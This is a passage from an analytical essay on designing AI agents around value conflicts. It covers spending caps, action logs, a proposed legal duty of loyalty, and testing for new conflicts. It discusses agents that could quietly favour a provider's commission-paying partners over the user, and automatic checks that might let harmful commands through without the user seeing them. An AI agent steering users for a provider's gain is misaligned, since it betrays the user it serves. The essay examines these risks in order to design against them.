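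Explicit rules have better support. People who wrote rules for the die-roll program were much more honest than those who set a profit dial, so an expense agent could ask Ana which meals were with clients instead of offering to maximise her refund. But in Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance about what an agent could do blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who decided about every action.

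The OpenClaw posts show why an alert can't replace a spending cap. One user in Ma and colleagues' study had set an alert at 40,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), which was meant to trigger a reduction to under 20,000. A message containing only the word "test" could still use more than 100,000. A cap has to stop the agent before it spends the money, so designers also have to decide what happens to an unfinished task. An agent that stops after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel could leave its user worse off than a small overspend would.

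Bills also didn't show which actions had cost money, so a useful log would list the cost of each action. Another user switched to a program that displayed the agent's steps and called it "a huge sanity saver". This shows that some people want a log, but not that a log helps them catch mistakes.

Long and Chilton suggest that agents report how results compare with what the user asked for. For example, an agent would tell the user that the flight cost $350 and arrives 30 minutes after the requested deadline, rather than just saying "Your flight is confirmed". They also suggest that agents check whether old permissions still apply. If a user lets an agent charge a personal card while the company account is unavailable, the agent should offer to switch back once the account works again. Both ideas are sensible, but Long and Chilton don't report testing either.

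### When no setting removes the conflict

Van de Poel lists four ways to handle a conflict between values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each value, specify the values differently so that the requirements no longer clash, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. The message "Ana can't make Thursday" avoids much of the conflict between courtesy and privacy. The conflict over the restaurant commission is harder to resolve, because the provider earns more when the agent favours the provider's partners, and Ana does better when the agent ignores those partnerships. The team can set a fixed minimum for everyone, let users choose, or have the parties negotiate while the system runs.

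Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue for a floor in the form of a legal duty of loyalty. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. It would include at least four obligations:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
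- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough. It helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Ana would also have to judge the agent's choice without seeing the restaurants it rejected. Their main example is Amazon, which in May 2026 combined its purchasing agent with an assistant that recommends products. They say users are not told how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

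The proposal has gaps. It would start with regulated fields such as healthcare and finance, so Ana's dinner might not be covered for years. The word "materially" would allow small biases that add up across millions of bookings. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is difficult, because users can't see a breach and few would sue over a small loss. They therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to register agent providers and forbid agents to gain at their users' expense, but by August it was still a discussion draft.

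A provider could adopt a loyalty rule before the law requires one. The norm might be that commissions do not affect the agent's choices, and the design requirement might be that the software ranking the restaurants has no access to commission data. Testers could randomly change which restaurants pay a commission, repeat the same 1,000 requests, and check whether the agent favors those that pay. This test would miss the bias if the agent searches only among partner restaurants, so testers would also have to compare its choices with restaurants that are not partners.

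There is a strong case for letting users choose when their preferences differ and their choices mainly affect themselves, as with the personal finance tasks in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. But a switch labelled "include partner offers" would make Ana responsible for a bias she can't see, and the provider would choose the default. Even if she accepted it repeatedly, that would be weak evidence that she likes the arrangement because, as Long and Chilton note, accepting a default out of convenience can reinforce it without showing that it is still appropriate. A commission-free version with a monthly fee would give her a real alternative, but only people who could pay would get a loyal agent.

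In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should negotiate among the people it affects, within the limits that law and safety impose. They call these limits hard ethics and the choices that remain soft ethics, a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, aviation rules are fixed, but the acceptable disturbance to wildlife may change with the season, and people may expect more privacy near their homes than in a nature reserve. Designers would therefore specify how the system learns, updates and enforces people's preferences, but leave many of the preferences themselves open.

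This might work better for Ana and Ben than any general setting. Her agent could learn that Ben wants to hear from her personally, and they could agree that the agent finds the date and Ana writes the reply. Such a conflict may not appear until two particular people start using the system.

Autili and colleagues propose a research agenda and have not built such a system. They point out that automated negotiation has mostly dealt with prices, and they leave open how to represent people who can't or don't take part, such as Ana's sister. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect everyone else. The used-car experiment is another reason for caution, because people with the same goal and information got very different deals through their agents.

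The provider's conflict of interest is the hardest case for both user choice and negotiation, because the provider has a stake in the result and would design the switch or run the negotiation. Loyalty to the user therefore belongs in the fixed floor, as does protection for people like Ana's sister, who can't change the settings or negotiate. Choice is better suited to Ana's own trade-offs, such as how many interruptions she will accept to avoid a mistake.

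### Testing the redesign for new conflicts

A redesign can ease one conflict and create another. Van de Poel recommends testing whether a prototype realises its intended value when people use it properly, and how well it still does so when they don't. For an agent that asks for approval when it detects a risk, the team should count leaks and check whether users still read the warnings. The team could plant one bad request early in a session and another after many harmless ones. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of requests grew, so a short test would make the approval step look safer than it is.

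The team also needs to track how much people delegate. Van de Poel gives the example of energy-efficient products, which cost less to run, so people use them more, which can cancel out the saving. Something similar could happen with privacy. If a better detector halves the share of messages that leak a secret, but people let the agent send three times as many messages, the number of leaks rises by 50%.

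*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes writing scenarios in which values conflict, getting stakeholders' reactions to them, and then turning them into targeted test cases. The scenarios can also provide triggers for changing the system after release. In Ana's case, "a friend's invitation clashes with a medical appointment" could become a permanent test. One trigger might be users deleting health details from more than a set share of the agent's drafts.

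Tests based on an old definition of a value can miss new complaints. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, raised the familiar question of what happened to people's data, but people also felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording. Van de Poel uses this case to show that the best conception of a value can change. An agent could pass every test for leaks while people object that it reads their letters to Ana at all. The team would then have to return to the top of the hierarchy and reconsider what it means by privacy.

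Chen and Zhu describe a project that predates today's agents and went through much of this loop. They and their colleagues built a recommendation system for WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who work on Wikipedia articles. They consulted stakeholders before designing the algorithm, revised it in response to feedback, and evaluated its acceptance and perceived effects as well as its accuracy.

It is harder to show that a study changed an agent already in public use. Anthropic's coding agent is a partial example from 2026, since the company made an automatic check the default. But its published experiment on dangerous commands may have led to that decision or only helped justify it after it was made. Stronger evidence would include dated records of the finding and the decision, and a repeat of the test on the new version. The company would also have to test for new problems, such as harmful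 commands that the automatic check lets through without the user seeing them.
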